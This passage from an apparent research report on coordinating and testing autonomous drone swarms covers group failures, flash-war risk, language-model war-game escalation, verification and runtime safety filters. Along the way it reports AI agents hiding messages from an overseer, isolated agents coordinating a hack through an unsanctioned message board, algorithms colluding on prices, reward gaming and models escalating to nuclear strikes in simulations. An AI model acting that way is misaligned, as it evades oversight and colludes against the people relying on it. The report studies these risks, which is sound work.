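There are therefore no public figures for how many machines each entry controlled, how often mixed groups failed or what happened when the link to the orchestrator broke. It is also unclear whether machines from different companies exchange messages directly or only through the orchestrator. To show that the orchestrator makes these machines cooperate, the evaluators would have to compare mixed groups with single-manufacturer groups on the same task, which would be a cross-play test with real vehicles. Repeating the test with the orchestrator's link cut would show how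 much the machines can coordinate by themselves.

### A standard, an orchestrator or learned adaptation

A common standard and a central orchestrator program both reduce how many translators engineers have to write. Ten manufacturers with ten message formats need 45 translators, one for each pair. With a standard or an orchestrator, each manufacturer needs only one. The standard is slower to change, because all the manufacturers have to agree and update their machines, but the machines can keep using it after losing contact with headquarters. An orchestrator can settle priorities among the machines as the mission changes, but only while its link to them works.

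Sharing one component makes failures rarer but larger. Suppose ten manufacturers each write their own coordination software, and each program has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault on any day. At least one manufacturer's machines will fail on almost 10% of days, but all ten will practically never fail together. If they all depend on one orchestrator with the same 1% chance of a fault, failures occur on only 1% of days but affect every machine. The average loss is the same. Separate programs are better if part of the force is enough for the mission, and a shared orchestrator is better if the mission needs every machine.

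A written standard is less exposed to programming errors because each manufacturer writes its own software, but a bad rule can still affect every manufacturer's systems. Hayler and colleagues found an example in a game where a bridge collapses if both agents stay on it too long. Pairs of Grok agents failed in 14% of games without the written principles and 30% with them, because the agents often waited for each other to step onto the bridge. Their average score still improved greatly because deadlocks had replaced collapses, and a collapse lost the agents 1,000 points while waiting lost them only one point per turn.

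Learned adaptation does not require manufacturers to agree in advance, and it may work with machines that no standard covers. *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (Kott and Stump, 2019) calls for training that teaches machines how to learn, so that they can adapt quickly, perhaps in a single step. But a machine that quickly adapts to an unfamiliar machine's behavior is easier to mislead than one that follows a fixed rule.

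Adaptation can fail even when neither system is trying to deceive the other. If the keep-left and keep-right robots both detect that they are blocked and both change sides, they block each other again. If each robot instead tosses a coin to decide whether to change sides, they have a 50% chance of getting past each other at each attempt and about a 97% chance within five attempts. A standard could resolve the block immediately by letting the robot with the lower identification number go first, with the coin toss as a fallback when jamming prevents them from exchanging numbers.

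## How can a group fail when every member works as designed?

A group can fail even when no member is faulty, because engineers usually test what each machine does, while the failure comes from how those actions combine. The keep-left and keep-right robots had each passed their own company's tests. *Institutional AI* (2026), which examines language models competing in simulated markets, cites research on more serious cases in which every agent follows its own rules, yet the group colludes or many of its members fail together.

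### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate even though someone is relying on them not to.

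Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two language models that decided how cars should make way for an emergency vehicle. One model was trained on the American convention of moving to the right, and the other on an Indian convention of moving to the left. The two trained models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Supply vehicles from two allied armies could block an ambulance in the same way if each army's vehicles followed a different convention.

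Units can be in conflict in this sense without being hostile. Suppose drones from two friendly units send video through the same relay, which slows down when it carries more than ten streams. An eleventh stream helps the unit that sends it but delays both units' video. Each unit therefore has a reason to keep adding streams until neither gets a usable picture. Hammond and colleagues describe a test in which 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution limits. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse of the shared resource in only 54% of cases.

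Drones on the same side can also collude. Suppose a commander uses one company's drones to check another's reports, and both companies train their drones to increase confirmed sightings. The checking drones can raise both companies' scores by confirming every report. Enough training can produce this behavior without any secret agreement. In an ordinary search, the same readiness to accept a partner's report would be useful. *Institutional AI* lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem.

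Reading the agents' messages may not reveal collusion. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. The experimenters had told it to hide the messages, so the result is not evidence that it would do so unprompted.

### Rewards earned in the wrong way

A group can also earn its reward in a way its designers never intended. Suppose ten drones earn a point each time two of them report the same vehicle within a minute. The designers want confirmed sightings from all over a valley. But if the drones form five pairs, circle one parked truck and report it every minute, they earn 300 points in an hour, while a real search that confirmed 40 vehicles would earn 40. Every report about the parked truck is true, so an engineer who checked the drones one at a time would find nothing wrong.

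The best-documented case of this kind involves German petrol stations, many of which began using programs in 2017 to adjust their prices automatically. Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned to collude. The evidence is indirect because it comes from margins, not from an inspection of the programs. Each program was presumably meant to raise its own station's profit, not to earn a shared reward, but the programs could reach this result only together.

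In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). This happened in a cyber evaluation, so it is weak evidence about drones in flight. Software agents can exchange long messages through any storage they share, while a drone depends on its radio and sensors, and its policy may be a tiny network that cannot write messages. The incident is more relevant to the computers that plan for the drones. If planning agents for two units share a map server, ordering that they be kept separate doesn't guarantee that they will be.

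### Cascades

In a cascade, one vehicle's evasive move forces a neighbour to move, which forces another to move, and so on. Suppose each move forces an average of *m* further moves. The first move then leads to *m* more, those lead to *m*<sup>2</sup>, and the expected total is

1 + *m* + *m*<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

as long as *m* is less than 1. If *m* is 0.45, one swerve leads to a total of about 1.8 moves, including itself. If *m* is 0.9, the total is 10. When *m* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the cascade may continue until the drones spread out or run out of neighbours.

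If *m* rises in proportion to density, doubling the number of drones in the same space could raise the number of moves from 1.8 to 10, even if each drone avoids its neighbour correctly every time. Trials at the lower density would have given little warning of this.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) calls this tight coupling, a term he borrows from the sociologist Charles Perrow. A system is tightly coupled when a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone has time to react. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the first chain of failures and automatic responses took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. Empty space between the drones in a swarm loosens the coupling, lowers *m*, and gives an operator more time to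 see what is happening.

### The same mistake everywhere

Thousands of copies of one program can easily make the same mistake at once without affecting one another. Scharre points out that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same error at once, because people in the same situation often reach different conclusions.

Agreement between copies is much less reassuring than it looks, because copies can make the same mistakes. Suppose a group accepts a sighting only if at least two of three drones agree, and each drone is wrong 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If the drones always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single drone.

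Real copies probably fall between these cases. If all copies err on the same 2% of scenes, and each errs independently on 3% of the rest, the majority is wrong about 2.3% of the time. Adding copies cannot bring this below 2%.

Scharre argues that people limited the Patriot losses of 2003 because they could halt the batteries after a mistake. A fully autonomous version might have repeated the mistake until it ran out of missiles. Using several different programs would also make shared mistakes rarer, but programs trained separately may follow incompatible conventions, so miscoordination may increase.

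### Deceiving a group

An enemy can cause similar failures deliberately by jamming communications, which cuts drones off from each other as well as from their orders. A drone that normally checks a report with nine neighbours may then be able to reach only one. If it needs at least three neighbours to confirm a report, it will ignore real warnings while the jamming lasts. It could relax that rule, but then it might accept a single false report. The designers have to choose between these errors before the mission, without knowing how many neighbours the drone will be able to hear.

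False identities can defeat a vote. If ten friendly drones each have one vote and one hostile device passes as eleven drones, the hostile device wins every vote. Adding friendly drones helps only if inventing identities is harder than building drones. Malware on a friendly machine is even harder to detect than a false identity because the machine's identity is genuine.

Kott and colleagues propose "disposable" security for very large networks, in which the network drops any device it suspects. Suppose 5 of 1,000 devices are compromised, and a test catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. The network would lose about 20 honest devices to remove four or five bad ones. A network of 1,000 can absorb that loss, but a swarm of eight may not be able to spare even one member. The rule also gives the enemy a reason to make honest devices look suspicious, because the group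 will then discard them.

Scharre distinguishes false data from what he calls behavioural hacking, in which an opponent exploits a system's predictable behaviour. This can work even when everything the system detects is real. For example, if drones always move away from an unknown aircraft, an opponent can clear an area by flying through it. Friendly machines need predictability to cooperate, but it also lets opponents exploit them.

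Having many systems can also help the defenders. Kott and colleagues observe that "lying consistently is difficult", especially to many different kinds of sensor. An enemy who wants to fake a vehicle might have to fool a camera, a microphone and a radar from several directions at once. A thousand copies of the same camera running the same program provide much less of this advantage. The sensors must also be able to share their reports, which jamming can prevent. Soldiers who suspect that an enemy controls part of the network may stop using good information, even if they are wrong.

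### The flash war argument

When two opposing autonomous forces meet, neither side can test in advance how they will behave together. Scharre argues that because competitors do not share their programs, their machines are more likely to interact in unexpected ways. The machines may act faster than people can follow, and each side has incomplete information and an incentive to exploit the other's behaviour. In Foreign Policy (2018), he called the possible result a "flash war".

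Knowing one side's program is not enough to predict whether a conflict will escalate. Suppose each force answers the other's last action at a fixed percentage of that action's strength. If one responds at 110% and the other at 95%, each full exchange multiplies the level of force by 1.045, and after 50 exchanges it is about nine times as high. If the first force responded at 100% instead, the level would fall to about 8% of where it began over the same 50 exchanges.

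Hammond and colleagues recount a harmless example of such a failure. In 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs kept responding to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook for about $24 million.

Scharre's main analogy is the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% within minutes. According to the first official report, an automated program made sales in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. Other trading programs reacted to the sales, and prices plunged. Exchanges have since added circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too quickly. They tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Scharre writes that in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'".

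### How well does the analogy hold?

The crash is a weaker precedent because its cause remains disputed. In 2015, U.S. prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said he was significantly responsible for one of the conditions behind the crash. Scharre reports this dispute and concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse. If manipulation was a major cause, the crash is better evidence for behavioural hacking than for accidental escalation between programs.

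Drones are also much slower than trades. Two groups 20 kilometres apart, each flying toward the other at 30 m/s, would meet in about five and a half minutes, and a commander could call one group back before then. But people would have much less time if the groups started closer together or used missiles, jamming or cyber attacks.

A fall in one share price can spread to other markets because many programs trade in several of them, but a clash between two patrols spreads only if other forces have orders or programs to respond to it. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that common fears about autonomous weapons overlook the larger process in which armed forces use them, and rates the feared risks as low. This is a good argument against the possibility of a whole war starting within minutes. It is weaker against the possibility of a local clash, and it loses force if armies automate more of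 the process to keep up with one another.

The missing arbiter is the strongest part of the analogy. A trading firm can switch off its program and keep its remaining shares, but a ship that stops defending itself while the enemy continues may sink. Each side therefore has a reason to wait for the other to stop first, even if both would prefer to stop together.

Scharre's best example of a human pause comes from 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve more missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. But people have also made the wrong decision under pressure, as on the USS Gettysburg, so a pause helps only if the person has time and has information the machine lacks.

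No past crisis between opposing autonomous forces can settle the question. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article in a U.S. Air Force journal, accepts that this creates a risk of "mistaking projections for data", but argues that defence planners have always had to make predictions from related evidence. The available evidence makes a brief, unintended clash between nearby machines plausible. A flash war also requires the clash to spread faster than leaders can stop it, and the 2010 crash is not evidence that it would.

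### Language models in war games

Several research teams have studied escalation by having language models play or advise national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models. In each simulation, one model controlled eight nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The simulations started from three different situations, and each was repeated ten times. All five models showed some escalation, even from a neutral start, often suddenly and unpredictably.

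Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral version with one small model. When they lowered the setting that controls how random its answers are from 1 to 0.01, the average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 3.33. When they instead told the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting, the score fell to 2.76 and the model took no nuclear actions.

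The original version averaged only 0.08 nuclear actions per nation, or about six over ten simulations, and these could have come from just one or two runs. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature, which is more than a test of one model can support. But their results are good evidence that the level of escalation depends heavily on how people set up the model.

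In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another or against copies of themselves. In each of the 329 turns, both players chose at the same time from 30 options, including eight concessions, which no model ever chose. Both sides made nuclear threats or sent other nuclear signals in 95% of games. The share of games in which a model used tactical nuclear weapons ranged from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.

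Each model played only 13 games, so one game more or less would change its percentage by about seven points. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study had not been peer-reviewed.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of the scenarios may explain part of the difference. The games also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that player was told it was an accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks resulted from these accidents, although in both cases GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme action.

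Changing the language of the instructions can change a model's decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of a crisis and asked them to choose only the last move. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often with Japanese instructions than with English ones. However, the researcher presented the crisis as a board game in which a strike was always the winning move, so a model that recommended one may have been playing the game well.

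*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test, put 151 scenarios to eight models in many variations to measure how stable their answers were. It collected about 380,000 answers and counted nuclear threats separately from nuclear use. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose one or the other in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and even the model that chose nuclear use most often did so in only 1.9% of its answers. These rates are much lower than Payne's, but one decision in a written scenario is not comparable with a whole game in which each side reacts to the other.

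Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed on only 43% of questions, and at least four agreed on 67%. A single answer is therefore a poor guide to what the same model would recommend if asked again. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. The test cannot show whether this reflects a reasonable judgement about North Korea's position or a bias in the models' training.

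None of these studies tests a flash war directly. The models took turns or answered single questions, so their speed did not matter, and they chose national policies instead of steering vehicles. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of nuclear missiles, but that armed forces already use such models to support decisions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation. A staff officer who asks a model for options after two drones collide could therefore get a more aggressive list than a colleague who words the question differently.

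### Hotlines between opponents

Opposing forces can deconflict too. The United States and Russia set up a deconfliction line during the war in Syria so officers could warn each other about flights and avoid collisions or misunderstandings. Staff tested the line regularly and sometimes used it to give notice of air strikes. In April 2017, Russia cut it in retaliation for an American strike. The two countries set up another line after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

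A line like this works best before aircraft meet, as a form of procedural control between rivals, and is less useful once machines are reacting to one another. In the earlier example of two groups of drones 20 kilometres apart, a five-minute call would leave about half a minute to act. Jamming might also prevent the officers from reaching their own drones.

Trust is a further difficulty. Scharre notes that the Soviet Union could have used its hotline to Washington in 1983 to ask whether the missiles were real. But Moscow would have learned very little from a denial, because a country that had launched missiles would have denied it too. A statement is more useful if the other side can check it. If an officer says that a drone has malfunctioned, the opponent can see whether the other drones turn back.

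### An agreement on incidents

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships and military aircraft that met at sea. Their crews were to keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and refrain from simulated attacks. In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could specify how far apart machines should stay, how they signal their actions and what they do after an unexpected contact. Neither side would have to reveal its programs, because the other could observe whether the machines followed the rules.

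Such rules would have to avoid creating new weaknesses. If every drone must retreat when a foreign drone comes within 500 metres, an opponent can push patrols out of an area without firing. If both drones must hold position, they may face each other until their batteries run low. A rule that both drones turn right and continue would avoid a collision without giving either side control of the area, but it would not settle who has a right to be there.

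This kind of agreement is most useful when both sides want to avoid a fight. It would do little once a war had begun, and it could not stop a government from ordering an attack and calling it a malfunction. The sides could make that excuse harder to use by agreeing to exchange their machines' recorded positions and speeds after a collision. Armed forces might refuse to share more, because a full recording could reveal what their sensors can detect. But positions and speeds alone could show whether a drone had drifted off course or turned towards the other machine.

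## How can a group that learns be tested and kept within limits?

No practical number of tests can show that a large group of learning machines is safe. Engineers therefore combine tests with mathematical proofs about the simpler rules the machines follow, and with runtime safety filters, which override any action that would break a stated limit.

Testing starts with single machines because one faulty machine can endanger any group, but these tests don't show how machines affect one another. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, warns that one agent's error can compound as it spreads to the agents that depend on it. It advises planners to map those dependencies and monitor the critical points. In a search group with only one relay drone, that drone is a critical point, so testers could delay its messages or remove it and observe what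 the others do.

### Ten versions and eight vehicles

A force that updates its software often will have several versions in service at once. With ten versions and a group of eight vehicles, the number of possible mixes is

17!/(8! × 9!) = 24,310

This counts only how many vehicles run each version. If it also matters which vehicle runs which version, perhaps because one vehicle carries the relay, there are 10<sup>8</sup> (100 million) arrangements.

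Each mix then has to work in different terrain and weather and against different enemies. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that the conditions facing an autonomous system could easily number in the billions to trillions. Even one billion conditions for each of the 24,310 mixes would give about 24 trillion cases.

Combinatorial testing makes the number manageable by covering every combination of two or three factors instead of every combination of all of them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on testing AI-enabled systems under operational conditions, names it as one of the methods to use. For the ten versions, three groups of eight are enough to test every pair of different versions together. The first group leaves out versions 1 and 2, the second 3 and 4, and the third 5 and 6. Each version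 is missing from at most one group, so at least one of the three groups contains both versions in any pair. Adding a fourth group, without versions 7 and 8, also covers every combination of three different versions.

This works if most failures involve only two or three versions. But a cascade of swerves might happen only when six vehicles run the same oversensitive version, and none of these groups has more than one vehicle running each version. Two vehicles in the same group may also never come close enough during the test to interfere with each other.

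### What a run of successful trials proves

After *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If each trial has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or roughly e<sup>−*pn*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3.

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, engineers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If each trial is a 20-minute flight, that is 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years of continuous flying. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 trials if the software stayed the same. If engineers fixed the fault, they would have to start the count again, because the earlier trials tested different software. Repeating the test for every mix of versions would take about 7.3 billion flights.

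The trials also have to be independent. A thousand flights over the same valley on the same calm day count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials, because testers learn little from them about how the group would behave in a mountain storm.

Published experiments fall well short of these numbers. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to reach their goals without colliding. In 1,200 test runs with three robots, each sensing only its own surroundings, none collided. The true collision rate could still be as high as 1 in 400 runs. The tests covered four settings, and the 300 runs in each can only rule out a rate above 1 in 100 for that setting.

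### Simulation and an opponent who adapts

A simulator can supply the missing trials. A hundred computers that each simulate a 20-minute flight in two minutes would finish 300,000 flights in a little over four days. But the resulting limit on the failure rate applies only to the simulated world. If one real flight in 1,000 involves something the programmers left out, such as a new kind of jamming, the group might fail on all of those flights. No number of simulated trials could then show that the real failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

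Engineers can check a simulator against real flights without measuring rare collisions. If the simulator predicts a near miss in one flight out of 20, then 400 real flights should produce about 20 near misses, and a count of 40 would reveal a serious error. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a series of such checks, in which engineers move the software from simulated aircraft to cheap drones and then to modified fighters before installing it in the final aircraft. Agreement on near misses is only indirect evidence about collisions, which may have different causes.

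An opponent who adapts is a more basic problem, because the 3/*n* rule assumes that future missions will resemble the trials. Suppose a group fails only when a decoy approaches at a particular speed and angle, which happens by chance in one flight in a million. A set of 300,000 random trials would have a 74% chance of never including that approach. But an enemy who discovers the weakness can repeat the approach on every mission, making failure almost certain.

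The guidebook therefore recommends that testers build simulated adversaries and employ teams who try to make the system fail, even after it enters service. It also warns that the testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats. Engineers can fix the weaknesses these teams find, but a search that finds none is less conclusive, because the enemy may look longer or try something else.

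### Proofs for groups of any size

Formal verification can cover every situation in a mathematical model, including those no tester would think to try. Engineers describe how the machines behave and which conditions must never occur, then use software to prove that the model cannot reach those conditions.

Some proofs hold for any number of agents. Suppose only one drone at a time may enter a narrow gap, and the group shares one electronic token. A drone may enter only while it holds the token, and may pass the token on only when outside the gap. The gap starts empty, and no permitted action creates another token or leaves a drone inside without it. Two drones can therefore never be in the gap together, whether the group has five members or five thousand.

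The proof holds only if its assumptions do. If a radio error duplicates the token, two drones may enter at once. If the drone holding the token crashes, no other drone can ever enter. That is safe but useless, so engineers need a separate proof that every waiting drone eventually gets through.

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) automates safety proofs for groups of unknown size. Every agent must follow one of a limited set of templates, which are rules that any number of agents can share. The paper states the assumptions under which the method's answers are correct and those under which it always reaches an answer.

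Learned policies are much harder to verify. The token proof covers two short rules, but a neural network may contain thousands of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "wait for the token". Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, point out that verifying even one network is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Verifying a group is harder still because each added member multiplies the number of joint situations. On their 20-by-20 grid, seven drones have about 1.6 billion billion possible combinations of positions.

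Farooq and Iqbal therefore checked simplified copies of the policies, for groups of five to seven simulated drones. They trained decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the neural networks. A checking program then calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision, below their limit of 1%. Of the 18 properties they checked, 16 held.

The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time, so over a run of 200 steps a tree and its network would disagree about four times. The checks do not cover what the network does at those steps. To see whether this mattered, Farooq and Iqbal also simulated the original networks, and the results differed from the calculated ones by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the trees were accurate enough, but it has the same limits as other evidence from trials.

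The method adds up the risk of collision for every pair of drones. The total is a valid upper bound even if the risks are linked, provided each pair's risk is correct, but it soon becomes too high to be useful as drones are added. If each pair has a risk of 0.03%, the total for ten drones (45 pairs) is 1.35%, already over the limit. For 100 drones (4,950 pairs) it is about 149%, which gives no information because a probability can't exceed 100%.

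Other researchers analyse the networks directly, but so far only for small groups. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) checks pairs of agents in groups of up to ten. It found that a common technique, calculating forward to every place an agent might reach, works poorly for agents trained to avoid collisions. The technique overestimates where agents can go, so two drones that pass closely but safely may appear able to collide. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) handles networks that remember earlier observations, but only for a fixed number of agents.

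### Runtime safety filters

Engineers can avoid verifying the whole learned policy by putting the most important limits in a separate runtime safety filter, which replaces any unsafe action before the motors respond. Control barrier functions are one way to calculate the replacement. The engineers then have to verify the filter and its model of the vehicle, however complicated the policy is.

A filter can guarantee that vehicles stay a set distance apart or inside a boundary, as long as its position data is accurate and the vehicles can carry out its commands. It cannot correct a wrong identification, such as when the Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as a missile. It also cannot correct poor judgement. If ten drones all circle the same parked truck and leave the rest of the valley unsearched, a separation filter will keep them a safe distance apart but will not send any of them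 to search elsewhere.

Sometimes no safe action is left. A drone flying at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If it first detects a wall 8 metres ahead and has no room to turn, it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s even with full braking. For such cases, Gadipudi and colleagues designed their filter to choose the action that breaks the limits least. This reduces the damage, but the filter's safety guarantee no longer holds.

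### When filters block one another

Filters that work correctly on each vehicle can still leave the group in deadlock. Suppose four drones reach a crossing from four directions at the same time, and each filter makes its drone wait for the one on its right. All four wait, and none can move without breaking its rule.

Two limits can also combine to leave a drone with no permitted height. If drones must stay between 50 and 100 metres high and keep 30 metres apart vertically, only two can fly above the same spot. A third drone arriving there would break one of the limits. Each limit is reasonable on its own, so checking one filter at a time would not reveal the problem.

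The fallback can be dangerous too. Flying home at a fixed height is sensible when one drone loses its link, but if jamming cuts off 50 drones at once, all 50 may head for the same landing site at that height. Testers therefore need to trigger the fallback in many vehicles together.

A joint filter can avoid some of these conflicts by choosing every vehicle's action together, but it needs each one's position and proposed action, and jamming can block this information. The filter also takes longer to run as the group grows. In Gadipudi and colleagues' tests, a joint filter for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available between commands. If the time rose only in proportion to the number of pairs of robots, the filter would use all the available time at about 34 robots.

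*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead gives each agent its own filter. With the better of two designs, the simulated agents had no collisions and still reached many of their targets. The other design balanced safety and performance less well. A local filter therefore need not reduce performance much, but its rules have to suit the task.

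### Violation rates and costs

A policy that scores well may still be unsafe without a filter. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a filter learned to earn a reasonable reward in a simulated grid but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. In another test, the researchers computed a filter to account for the worst moves a simulated pursuer could make. This protects better than random testing, although a real pursuer might be faster than the simulated one.

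Filters may not prevent every collision. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested one on a robot with a learned policy. The filter cut the share of runs with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27% and raised the share in which the robot finished its task safely from 29.35% to 50.43%. The robot completed its task, safely or not, in 61.38% of runs with the filter and 62.93% without it, which is not a statistically significant difference. The filter was clearly worth using, but the test involved only one robot, and collisions at the rate that remained would quickly destroy a swarm.

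Training with a filter can also hide how dangerous a policy is without it. If the filter turns both an unsafe proposal and a safe one into the same safe action, both receive the same reward, so training does not favor the safe one. When Gadipudi and colleagues trained robots this way with a standard learning method and then switched the filter off, the robots collided in 98% of runs. If a sensor fault disabled the filter in service, such a group could immediately become dangerous. Testers should record how often the filter intervenes and repeat some simulated runs without it.

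Gadipudi and colleagues tried to solve this by training the policy on the actions the filter chose, including its choices in artificial near-collisions. The table compares their method with an earlier one that penalises unsafe proposals and was originally designed for single robots. In both tests, three simulated robots with momentum had to pass four obstacles without a filter.

| Training method | What each robot could sense | Runs with a collision | Robots that reached their goals |
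|---|---|---|---|
| Gadipudi and colleagues | Its surroundings | 0% | 93.4% |
| Gadipudi and colleagues | The whole scene | 8.3% | 98.9% |
| Earlier method | Its surroundings | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| Earlier method | The whole scene | 67.3% | 12.4% |

With the newer method, robots that sensed only their surroundings were safer but reached their goals slightly less often. Each needed only 0.6 milliseconds to choose an action, even in a group of 20. But policies trained with three robots prevented all collisions only in groups of up to eight. Gadipudi and colleagues flew small quadrotors with these policies, but no more than five at a time.

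If a robot can change velocity instantly, there is a proven limit on how far it can cross its safety margin without a filter. Let *α* be the filter's setting for how fast the margin may shrink, and suppose the policy never exceeds the permitted rate by more than *ν*. The robot then never crosses the margin by more than *ν*/*α*, however long it runs. If *ν* is 0.1 m/s and *α* is 0.5 per second, the limit is 20 centimetres, which the designer can add to the required distance.

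Their limit on the probability of a collision also requires that the robots not encounter any type of situation much more often in service than in the training samples. An enemy can break this assumption by herding drones into unusual positions.

### Should machines keep learning after deployment?

Every change to a policy weakens the evidence from earlier tests. The Department of Defense guidebook says that if a system keeps learning in service, its test results are only a "snapshot". It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might prevent another accident, but it could also keep the vehicle off every dirt road. A system may also forget its training for rare but important situations because it spends most of its time on routine ones.

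One side in this debate would therefore freeze each policy before the mission and retest every update. The case for this is stronger for groups than for single machines, because eight drones that learn separately from their own flights soon have eight different policies, a combination testers will never have tried. The conventions they use to coordinate can also diverge.

Others argue that a force with frozen policies falls behind its enemy. If the enemy changes its jamming every 30 days, and the force needs 10 days to train a new policy and 25 to test it, each update arrives five days after the jamming has changed again. If testing took five days, the update would be useful for half of each 30-day period. Even retraining within 24 hours, as British forces can do for image software, is of limited use if testing takes weeks.

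The guidebook supports parts of both arguments. It lists the dangers of learning in service and the risk that an enemy could exploit a system that could have learned but did not. It also warns that excessive testing can delay useful improvements. But it reports no experiment that tests a frozen group and a learning one against the same changing opponent, so the size of the advantage of learning is unknown. An enemy can also feed misleading examples to a learning group, so more learning might make the group perform worse.

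The Department of Defense test manual states that it does not apply to reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the learned coordination described so far, and that officials will update it when suitable procedures mature. The Pentagon's operational test office lists testing weapon systems "built to change over time" among its aims (DOT&E, 2024).

### Bounded adaptation, staged release and rollback

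Bounded adaptation lets machines change a few settings within a range that engineers have tested. For example, a group might adjust its spacing from 15 to 40 metres but not change its rule for who goes first. With five adjustable settings, testers could try every combination of highest and lowest values in 32 tests for each scenario. This assumes the values in between are no more dangerous, which testers would have to check. It also assumes the whole group shares the same settings. If each of eight drones could choose its own combination, there would be about 61.5 million mixes.

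In a staged release, a new policy first runs without controlling anything, so engineers can compare its proposals with the old policy's actions. This reveals obvious errors, but not how other drones would react to the new policy, because they are still responding to the old one. The force then installs the update on a few vehicles before the rest. If the update causes a failure in 1% of flights, there is only an 18% chance of seeing a failure in the first 20 flights, but a 95% chance of seeing one in 300. A staged release therefore limits the losses from a bad update more reliably than it prevents them.

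To avoid mixed groups, it is safer to update one whole group at a time and keep it away from the others until testers have tried the two versions together.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a problem. The manual requires testers to support monitoring in service, including ways to revert to earlier versions or safer modes. In a group, the order to roll back has to reach every member. If jamming blocks it for three drones out of eight, the group is left with an untested mix of versions. One solution is to switch versions only on the ground and give drones in the air a simple fallback that works alongside both versions. Rolling back may also bring back the weakness that the update was meant to fix.

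The force also has to detect a bad update before it can roll it back. Suppose a group normally has one near miss in 100 flights, and an update doubles the rate. If the force rolls back whenever it counts ten or more near misses in 500 flights, it will reject a harmless update only about 3% of the time, but it will miss the doubled rate about 46% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more bad updates but also reject more harmless ones. Pooling records from several groups would give a clearer answer sooner, but only if the groups all run the same version in similar conditions.

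## How much can people supervise, and who answers for the result?

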